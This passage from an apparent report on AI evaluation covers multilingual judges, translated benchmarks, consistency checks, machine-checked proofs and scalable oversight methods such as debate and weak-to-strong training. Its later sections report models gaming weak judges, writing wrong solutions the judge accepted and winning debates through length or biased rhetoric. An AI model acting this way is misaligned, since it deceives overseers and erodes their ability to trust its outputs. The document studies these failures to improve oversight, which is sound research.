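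The same review covers a study that compared AI judges with people. Their average agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.49 when they chose the better of two answers and 0.31 when they scored single answers. Agreement on single answers was significantly lower in Bengali and Odia. Another reviewed study used an AI judge in several languages without checking it against people.

A consistent judge can still be wrong. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), the basic judge was most consistent on MMLU-ProX, a set of exam questions, with a kappa of 0.55, but only 56% of its verdicts there were right. On XStoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a story, its kappa was 0.24 and its accuracy was 74%. Voting among the language versions did not reliably help. It raised accuracy by about one percentage point on four of the six datasets but lowered it from 59% to 49% on another and from 67% to 50% on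 the last.

A consistency check is therefore best for finding problems. If the verdict changes with the language, a speaker should look at the case.

### Translated benchmarks or local ones?

Many tests in smaller languages are translations of English ones. Translation is cheap, and it lets developers compare results across languages because every version contains the same questions. But a low score may be due to the translation rather than the system.

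*SEATauBench* (2026) translates a test in which AI agents use software tools to help a customer into Southeast Asian languages, and asks native speakers to review about 90 pieces of text per language. A translation passes if it keeps the meaning, gives the agent or customer enough information to act correctly, and sounds natural. Reviewers are told not to mark something as an error only because they would have worded it differently.

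Automated checks can cover more text. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) applies them to EU20, a suite of benchmarks translated into European languages. These checks would be less reliable in languages like Emakhuwa, where the quality estimators are weakest.

A benchmark can test the wrong things even when it is translated perfectly. The person who checked the Jinghpaw translation of FLORES+ knew no accepted word for a "pit stop" in motor racing and no native word for "spring", since the region where people speak Jinghpaw does not have four seasons. Taguchi and colleagues found that translation systems trained on natural Jinghpaw text did poorly on FLORES+ but much better on a separate test the team had built. A developer who relied on FLORES+ might have rejected the systems that would be more useful to Jinghpaw speakers.

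Locally written tests, such as the Kenyan and Nigerian patient cases described earlier, avoid this problem. However, they take longer to make, and developers cannot directly compare scores from different local tests. A developer could use a translated test to look for large gaps between languages and a local test to decide whether the system is fit for use.

### Speech recognition without transcripts

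The usual measure of speech recognition compares the system's text with a transcript by a person:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

Differences in accepted spelling also distort this measure. If a speaker says ten words and the system writes two of them in a different accepted spelling, the word error rate is 20% even though the system recognized every word correctly. Evaluators can reduce the problem by agreeing on a list of equivalent spellings before scoring.

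Without transcripts, an evaluator can estimate a speech recognition system's error rate from its confidence in each word. Suppose the system writes 90 words with an average confidence of 0.9. If it is well calibrated, about 9 of them are wrong, which suggests an error rate of 10%. But the speaker may have said 100 words, 10 of which the system skipped. The estimate leaves these out because skipped words have no confidence score. Counting them, the true error rate would be about 19%.

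Another approach is to train an estimator on recordings that have transcripts, much like quality estimation for translation. The estimator is likely to have the same weakness in languages missing from its training data.

Comparing two speech recognition systems' transcripts of the same recording gives a minimum for their combined errors. If the recording has 100 words and turning one transcript into the other takes 30 word changes, at least one system has a word error rate of 15% or more. Spelling differences also count as changes, so the evaluator has to remove them first.

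The cheapest method is often to have volunteers read prepared sentences aloud, since the evaluator already has the transcripts. People read more clearly than they talk, though, so a system that does well on these recordings may do badly with a worried parent describing a child's symptoms. People who speak a language but don't write it can still help by using the system for a task, such as asking for a clinic's opening hours, and reporting whether it did what they asked.

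### Checking a language system after release

Users can report errors that tests missed, and many translation tools let them suggest corrections. But a correction may only reflect the user's own dialect, and users who cannot read the source language will rarely notice a wrong meaning. A low number of corrections may mean that the system works well or that hardly anyone uses it.

A developer can also count how often people switch from their own language to another during a conversation. If 10% of people who start a conversation in Luo switch to English within three messages, and this rises to 25% after an update, the update has probably made the system's Luo worse. The developer should look for changes in the rate, which means little by itself because many bilingual people mix languages all the time. People who speak only Luo cannot switch and may leave instead, so the developer should also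 count abandoned conversations.

Neither signal shows what went wrong, so somebody still has to read the output. Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, could help organise this. Its members took part in both the audit by Kreutzer and colleagues and the corrections to FLORES. A standing panel could grade a random sample of output every month, along with some cases where users switched or complained. Two people should grade part of the sample independently, so the developer can tell a real decline in quality from a change in how strict the graders are.

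Grading can be inexpensive. Li, Wang and colleagues paid each rater about $590 for 3,300 grades, or 18 cents per grade. That is about a fiftieth of the price of a graded medical answer in Rwanda. At that rate, a monthly check in which two people each grade 200 translations would cost about $72. Finding qualified people and keeping them involved is likely to be harder than paying them, and medical text would also require someone with clinical knowledge.

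A panel also needs access to the system's output and some power to act on what it finds. Baker (2026), in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*, reports that developers in Inuit Nunangat, the Inuit homeland in Canada, want Inuktitut language technology to stay community-owned. Their stated reason is to combat malicious uses of AI. Ownership would also let the community see errors and withdraw a faulty system without asking an outside company.

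### Too few readers on the Greenlandic Wikipedia

Machine-translated nonsense can build up when almost nobody checks it, as happened in the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia. A member of Wikimedia's Language Committee announced the edition's closure on 12 September 2025, in a statement reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. About 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Some of the nonsense came from experimental translation programs and, more recently, from AI tools such as Google Translate.

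The edition had one active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically and had to find and delete such text. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found that many pages looked like plausible Greenlandic only to outsiders. The usual signs of trouble were little help, because an uncorrected article has the same edit history whether it has no errors or nobody has read it.

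Developers also had little material for testing a translator. *Tokenization on Trial* (2025) presents the first collection of matched Danish and Greenlandic legal sentences aligned with human help. Wikipedia is a common source of training data, so nonsense in a small edition can end up in the next translation system, which then produces more of it. WikiMatrix came from Wikipedia, and an audit found that fewer than half of its sentences were correct in 19 of the 20 languages checked.

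The edition had some problems that AI did not cause. It had never had a viable community, and the committee member also cited an apparently negative attitude in Greenland towards the project. Machine translation made things worse because people who did not know the language could add text faster than one administrator could remove it.

When more people can read the text, they do catch such errors. Holwerda (2026), in *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a report that Wikipedia editors restricted contributors paid to translate articles with AI, after finding that the translations had introduced errors. A small edition could keep machine translations unpublished until a fluent reader approves them. It would grow only as fast as its few readers could review translations, but the administrator would no longer have to search for nonsense already online.

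## What can be checked when nobody knows the right answer?

A fluent reader could have caught the errors in the Greenlandic Wikipedia, but for some questions no expert knows enough to spot a wrong answer. Nobody yet knows who will win an election in 2030, and nobody plays chess well enough to grade the best chess programs move by move. An evaluator can still look for contradictions among a system's answers and, for some tasks, test an answer directly with a computer or in a laboratory.

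### How much error does a contradiction prove?

Suppose a system gives an event a 60% chance of happening and, when asked separately, a 50% chance of not happening. The true chances must add up to 100%, but these add up to 110%, so the two errors must total at least 10 percentage points, whatever the true chance is.

If a system gives different yes-or-no answers to two wordings of the same question, at least one answer must be wrong. Let e₁ and e₂ be the system's error rates on two wordings of the same set of questions, and let d be the share of questions on which its answers differ. Then e₁ + e₂ ≥ d, so the average error rate is at least d/2. If the answers differ on 12% of the questions, the average error rate is at least 6%.

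This is only a lower bound on the error rate. A system that answers "yes" to every question, however it is worded, never contradicts itself, but it may be wrong half the time. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance also passes the first test.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general method. The evaluator finds a set of questions whose right answers must be related in a known way and searches for cases where the system's answers break that relation. For example, a team must get through the group stage to win the World Cup, so a system that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group. Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules that hold without exception. This means they find fewer errors, but every violation of such a rule is a real error.

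### A chess program that contradicts itself

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that plays better than any person. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). No expert can say whether a rating of 0.3 is right, but a beginner can see that some positions must have the same rating. For example, if a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change who should win. Rotating the board also makes no difference if there are no pawns and castling is impossible.

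Fluri and colleagues measured how often the ratings of such positions differed:

| Positions that should have the same rating | Number tested | Differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after rotating or flipping the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Before and after the program's own best move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
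| Before and after the players swap sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If two ratings that should be equal differ by 0.5, at least one of them is wrong by 0.25 or more. A gap this large occurred for about 180 of the 200,000 rotated positions. The rotation test had the highest rates partly because it recorded the largest gap among several versions of each board.

Some of these errors would lose games. In one position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it rated Black's chance at 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

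Letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. If that trend continued, a hundredfold reduction would take between 160 and 6,000 times as much searching. Random testing also missed many failures. An algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to widen the gap found up to nine times as many. A low violation rate on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence that a system will be reliable against an opponent who is looking for its failures.

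Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 as forecasters. When the models predicted sports records for successive years, they sometimes predicted that a record would get worse, which cannot happen because a record stands until somebody beats it. When GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions, it was sometimes more likely to release a suspect after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's history. The rule that a longer criminal history should not make release more likely is weaker than the chess rules, because it depends on a widely shared view of how judges should decide and not on logic alone.

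Both language models are several generations old, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes this simple. But the chess program was far better than any person, so greater ability does not remove contradictions altogether.

### Do consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

An evaluator must normally wait for the outcomes to measure a forecaster's accuracy. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

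*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) compares the Brier scores of a range of AI forecasters with how badly they contradict themselves. One of its measures of contradiction is based on the profit a trader could make from it. With the 60% and 50% forecasts above, a trader could charge the forecaster 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the event happens and 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 either way. Across forecasters, some of the consistency checks correlated strongly with the Brier score, so an evaluator could use them to get an early indication of which forecaster is better.

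However, the contradictions themselves worsen the Brier score only slightly. Changing the two forecasts to 55% and 45% removes the contradiction and improves the score whatever happens, but only by 0.0025 per forecast. Most of the correlation therefore probably exists because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. Adjusting a weak model's forecasts until they agreed with one another would greatly improve its results on the consistency checks but barely improve its accuracy.

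The Brier score is also an imperfect measure. A stronger model whose training data end earlier can score worse than a weaker one because it knows less about recent events.

### Can a model label its own training data?

Developers can use consistency to train a model as well as to test it. They usually teach a language model a new task with labelled examples, but unsupervised elicitation tries to do without the labels. It assumes that the model has already learned the relevant concept, such as whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, from its training text.

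Wen and colleagues presented the best-known method, internal coherence maximization, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). It looks for the labels that fit together best according to the model itself:

score = α × Σ log P(label of case i | case i and all the other labelled cases) − number of contradictions

The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others. The second part penalizes labels that cannot all be right, for example when two solutions to the same problem are both labeled correct but end in different answers. The number α is the weight on the first part.

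There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all. For large datasets, the method searches as follows:

1. The model labels every case.
2. Where labels contradict each other, the method replaces them with the most probable combination that does not.
3. It divides the cases at random into several groups, keeping cases that could contradict each other together.
4. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on all the other groups, has that copy relabel the group, and resolves any new contradictions.
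5. It merges the new labels, trains the model on them, and repeats from step 3.

According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this method and several related ones, including debate between models, have matched the performance of models trained on correct labels, even though the method uses only the questions. The paper also notes that the process is not fully unsupervised, because the model's knowledge comes from an enormous amount of existing text.

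Internal coherence does not guarantee that the model has found the right concept. Suppose a health ministry has changed its malaria guideline, and a model has to label 100 pieces of advice as right or wrong. The model has read much more about the old guideline, so it can predict each label from the others with a probability of 0.95 if it labels by the old guideline, but only 0.80 if it labels by the new one. Neither set of labels contains a contradiction. Leaving out α, the old guideline's labels score 100 × log 0.95, or about −5, and the new guideline's labels score 100 × log 0.80, or about −22. The search will choose the old guideline's labels, and training on them will make the model apply that guideline more reliably.

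*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* gives a condition that rules this out. It proves that this kind of self-improvement succeeds when the model's prior (what it expects before seeing any labels) closely approximates the process that produces the real answers. For a search with no labels, the paper offers only a conjecture about when it works as well as training with labels. The condition makes sense, but an evaluator cannot confirm that it holds without some of the real answers. In the malaria example, a doctor who knew about the change would need to look at only a few of the labels.

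### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can certify that an answer is right. A mathematician or an AI model writes the proof in a language such as Lean, in which every step is explicit. A program then accepts the theorem only if each step follows from earlier ones or from the axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or whether anyone else could have found it.

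Experts can be a poor substitute for this kind of check. Computer scientists have long wanted to know how quickly a computer can multiply two matrices, which are square grids of numbers. For large n-by-n matrices, the best possible method takes about n^ω steps. ω must be at least 2, because the answer has n² entries, and by 2024 the best known method had an exponent of about 2.371. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls often hearing colleagues express "extreme confidence" that ω was 2. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. If a panel of those colleagues had served as the reference standard, it would have marked the correct answer wrong.

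Experts also disagreed about the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Roughly, an operator is a rule that moves the points of the space, and an invariant subspace is a smaller part that the rule never moves points out of. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts the history. In 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer was yes, but a gap in the argument emerged within days and they withdrew it. Per Enflo posted another argument for yes in 2023. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude that proves the answer is no, along with a version in Lean.

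Outsiders can repeat these checks without understanding the argument. Go Check Yourself (GCY), a website that audits computer-checked proofs, rebuilt the Lean version from its source files. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three separate checking programs accepted the proof, which used only Lean's three standard axioms. To test whether the check could fail, the auditors removed the word "closed" from the theorem, which makes it false, and Lean rejected the proof. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes a similar rebuild of the matrix multiplication proof, which two checking programs accepted.

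A proof checker can have bugs, so it helps to use more than one. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows a bogus proof, short enough to fit in a screenshot, that Lean appeared to accept. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Both of Go Check Yourself's rebuilds used version 4.34.1, which came after the fix. A second checker written by different people in a different programming language is unlikely to have the same bug, and assuming so is much safer than assuming that two AI judges are independent.

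This method can check proofs that are too long for people to read in practice. In the 1990s, experts took months to verify Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the real theorem that the bogus proof imitated. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a Lean proof of it in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. At one line per second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 450 days just to read it.

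Results without a machine-checked proof are less reliable. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from the same collection in October because of a sign error. None of the three had a Lean proof.

### Did the computer check the right theorem?

A checker shows that the proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement expresses the question mathematicians wanted answered. For the invariant subspace problem, the type of space matters. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that the answer is no for Banach spaces in general, a broader class that includes Hilbert spaces. If the Lean statement had allowed any Banach space, the computer would have accepted a correct proof of an old result. Go Check Yourself therefore traced every definition in the statement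 back to Lean's standard library and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces.

Checking the statement is much less work than reading the proof. In the matrix multiplication project, the statement is in a short, readable file. A tool called Comparator checks that the long proof establishes exactly that statement and adds no axioms. Anthropic used a comparator in the same way to confirm that its version of Fermat's Last Theorem matched the one already in Lean's library.

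The formal statement can still differ from the one in the paper. Maier points out that OpenAI's paper allows methods that use division, but the Lean version allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Strassen showed in 1973 that leaving out division does not change the exponent over infinite number systems, so the difference is minor. But the Lean proof does not cover the paper's more precise claim about how many operations a matrix of each size requires. In its files for the invariant subspace proof, Anthropic acknowledges that no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the paper, and lists the differences. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, one estimate in Lean includes a factor of two that the paper omits.

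A person who doesn't know the field may not be able to do even this part. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes asking Claude to formalize a new theorem in financial mathematics, a subject in which Traytel admits to being "quite clueless". After three weeks, Claude had produced a complete proof of more than 100,000 lines. Traytel could be confident that the proof was valid, but the theorem's statement is complex, and only someone who knows the subject could say whether the formal version captures it. The shortage of experts is much less severe for this check, because one specialist can read one page instead of 100,000 lines.

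### Does anyone understand the proof?

A correct proof can leave people knowing that something is true without knowing why. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because of this problem. Its *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI makes it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems "without the need for the authors to understand the problem". Such authors could not answer basic questions about their own results or suggest what to study next.

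STOC now limits each author to five submissions, publishes every submission with its authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Its *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper because of a poor talk alone. Despite the limit, STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years.

If a computer can certify a proof, expert reviewers are most useful for judging whether the result matters and what follows from it. This helps justify the rules, though they may seem harsh on an author with a correct proof and a bad video. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example of a result that people missed. To prove its result about matrices, OpenAI's model first proved a new lower bound on how hard it is to tell whether all the items in a list are different. Researchers had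 sought a bound of this kind since the 1970s. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the bound, and two outside mathematicians found it after publication.

### Letting an experiment decide

Some answers cannot be proved but can be tested by experiment. One example is the design of binders, small artificial proteins that attach tightly to a target molecule, for instance to block it. An expert cannot reliably tell from a new design whether the protein will bind, but a laboratory can make it and measure whether it does.

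In November 2026, OpenAI reported protein designs from its general-purpose GPT-6 models in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*. Laboratory tests identify the failures before anyone uses the designs, so a success rate that would be dangerous in a doctor's advice is acceptable here. If each design has an independent 11% chance of success, a team that tests 20 has about a 90% chance of finding at least one binder.

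The 11% figure applies only to the designs that reached the laboratory. Specialized biology models helped choose those designs, and nobody knows how many of the rejected ones would have worked. To find out, the team would have to test a random sample of the rejects, as in tuberculosis screening. Binding is also only a proxy for whether a protein will work as a drug, because a protein can attach to its target and still fail if it is toxic or the body breaks it down too quickly.

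Experiments also cost money and take time, so they suit tasks where one test shows whether one answer is right. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) announces a protein design competition with laboratory tests for over 5,000 designs. With that many tests, an evaluator could measure a success rate of 11% to within about 0.9 percentage points, without asking an expert to judge any design.

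### Tasks that nobody can check this way

The Rwandan health worker who asked how to help a distressed woman cannot use any of these methods to judge the reply. There is no theorem to prove, and no single experiment could show whether the advice was right for that woman. The same is true of much of the work people want to give AI systems, such as planning a country's vaccination program or deciding which line of research to pursue.

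*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that a developer can have a computer score millions of attempted proofs and train the model on the results, but cannot do the same with vaccination plans. If so, AI systems improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to check. Success in mathematics is then weak evidence that a system can produce good vaccination plans, and an evaluator who measures only what is easy to verify will overestimate the system's general ability.

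An open-ended task often has parts that can be checked. For a vaccination plan, a program can confirm that the doses add up, and a clerk can confirm that the cited guidelines exist. An evaluator can also ask for the plan twice, listing the districts in a different order each time, and see whether the same districts come first. Any failure means the plan needs correcting, but a plan that passes every test could still send vaccines to the wrong places. Someone would have to judge that from the arguments for and against the plan.

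## Can weaker judges oversee stronger systems?

A person judging an AI system's vaccination plan by the arguments for and against it may know much less about vaccination than the system does. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge unaided. Most of these methods use AI to help the supervisor, for example by having a second model look for faults in the first model's answer.

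Methods for overseeing stronger systems with weaker judges are hard to test, because when nobody can judge the task, researchers can't tell whether the method worked. They therefore test these methods on tasks that some people can judge, and involve those people only at the end, to check the results.

### Sandwiching

The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 under the name sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people:

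1. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than most people but is less reliable than experts.
2. Non-experts try to get dependable answers out of the model. They may question it however they like, but they may not consult experts or anything experts have written.
3. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts score the result.

As an example, Cotra asked whether people with no clinical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice without consulting a clinician or a textbook.

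*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first test. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with and without access to a chat model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialized exams (MMLU). Others were about a story of about 5,000 words (QuALITY), and participants had only five minutes, which was not enough time to read it.

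| | People alone | Best result for the model alone | People with the model | Experts (earlier estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% | 90% |
| Timed story questions | 49% | 67% | 77% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than either alone, but the test was small and lenient. Each row is based on four people, after the researchers excluded a fifth participant who did very well without help. The researchers used an answer key in place of experts. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. A real overseer could not do this. Even so, when the group's combined vote was as confident as the scale allowed (99%), it was right on only 81% of the exam questions.

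Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) reanalyzed these data and found that on the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The researchers suspect that part of the gain came from people simply answering when they knew the answer and copying the model when they didn't.

A person can outscore a model without spotting any of its mistakes, by copying its answer whenever they don't know their own. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 55%. The model is right 65% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person copies the model instead of guessing, they score 40% + 60% × 65% = 79%. If the model knew everything the person knows and still scored 65% overall, copying would give the person only 65% too.

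Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, few of which participants could answer. The 192 participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to a model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have scored higher by always copying its answers.

### How debate works

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides which is right. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, so that telling the truth would be the best way to win.

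Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran debates about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not:

1. Each debater receives the story, a question and one of two possible answers to defend.
2. Both write an argument of up to 150 words without seeing what the other is writing. A tool marks which of their quotations really occur in the story.
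3. They do this for three rounds, and in each round they can respond to the earlier arguments.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks an answer.

For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, a model assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Researchers call this consultancy. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%.

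Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating many arguments and keeping those most likely to win. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. This is some of the best evidence that debate could keep working as models improve.

But these judges could not read the story, and the debaters could show them genuine passages from it, so debate may have helped mainly by supplying evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic problems where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat the single adviser on every task. But on the tasks where the judge saw everything, debate did little or no better than a weaker judge answering alone.

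The researchers also let the models choose which answer to defend, which is closer to normal use. A single adviser convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the adviser, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice, but they also doubted right ones slightly more often.

### Can confirmation bias defeat the judge?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and trust information that supports what one already believes. An overseer who knows that a model is usually right may start out believing its answer and let that belief affect how they interpret all later evidence.

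In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, along with GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time. The freelancers spent about 20 minutes per question checking the answer online. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after this research even when the answer was wrong, despite a bonus of $15 per correct answer. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. They scored 73%, and those without the list scored 74%.

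Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen the model's answers. This result is consistent with the answers having kept the other participants from scoring higher, but ten people are too few to show that.

Hiding the model's answer from the judge would help, and debate makes this possible because the judge sees a case for each side. Recchia and colleagues doubt that hiding the answer would always be enough, since an overseer can often guess it. For instance, people checking whether a model is safe to release know that its own answer will probably be yes.

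Two experiments suggest that debate can still move people who start with firm or mistaken beliefs. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited people with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known technologies and arranged for about half of their 507 participants to start with a false belief about the topic. The table shows accuracy without help and then with it, with the story experiment for comparison:

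| Task and judges | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden story, people | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Hidden story, AI models | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| COVID-19 claims, people | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Little-known technologies, people | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, judges with mainstream views also switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often with debate (9% of debates) than with a single adviser (23% of sessions).

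The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. There were two possible answers, so people who forgot their first choice and guessed at random would also have risen from 41% to about 50%. With roughly 100 people in each of the experiment's five groups, the gap between 58% and 49% could be due to chance. Combining several people's verdicts after the debate looked more promising. The accuracy of votes weighted by confidence rose from 46% to 65%, though letting people discuss the debate before voting added nothing.

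A more basic problem with these comparisons is that the single adviser is wrong half the time, which makes it easy to beat. Real models are right much more often. As of July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten a leading model that argued for the answer it preferred. The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues is not such a test, because it also assigned the adviser its answers.

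Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, and a judge who hears a debate picks the right answer 70% of the time, whether the model is right or wrong. The judge would reject 70 of the model's 100 errors but also 270 of its right answers. Replacing the model's answers with the judge's verdicts would cut accuracy from 90% to 70%. The verdicts could still help choose which answers to check further, since the 340 rejected answers would contain most of the errors. In practice the judge would probably do worse on the questions the model gets wrong, because they tend to be harder.

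Judges can also respond to how an argument sounds. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 369 people in which rhetoric designed to exploit common biases moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong.

### When the judge is an AI model

Human judges are too slow and expensive to grade the millions of answers used in training, so developers would like a weaker, trusted model to do it. Results for AI judges are mixed. In tests by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. But the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%, no better than guessing.

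*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a form of debate in which one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. The paper compares this with a single adviser who defends its own solution, the harder baseline that the human experiments lack. Debate helped in three of five pairings of strong models with weaker judges, by 7 to 16 points on an F1 score averaged over right and wrong solutions. The improvement came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions.

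Critique helped only in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. In the other two pairings, judges did much less checking after seeing a critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and later rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

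Weak judges may do better when the models cooperate rather than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step and show the judge the result. This beat debate by an average of 6.3% with the weakest judges, but did about 3% worse with stronger ones. These figures come from a single pair of models.

### Training against a judge

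All the debates described so far used models that had not been trained to win them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge and its verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the trained model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

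They then trained the same model to act as both the solver and a critic that gets a higher reward when the judge rejects the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

The slower decline matters more than the two extra points because a developer without true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Such a developer sees only the reward, which keeps rising. Debate alone did not remove this problem. In early runs, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at great length. The researchers could recognize this failure because they had the true answers, and they had to limit the critic to 150 words or fewer.

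### Weak-to-strong training

Another approach is to accept that the supervisor makes mistakes and hope that a stronger model will learn something better than what it is taught. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this by letting a small model play the part of the human supervisor:

1. Train a small model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label new cases, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. This is the student.
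3. Train another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model could do with perfect supervision.

The result is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong ceiling is 80% and the student scores 72%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gap. A student that only copied the supervisor, including its mistakes, would recover none of the gap.

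On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2, which was released four years earlier. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes this term as reinforcing the stronger model's confidence in its own predictions. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, a task closer to how developers train models to behave well.

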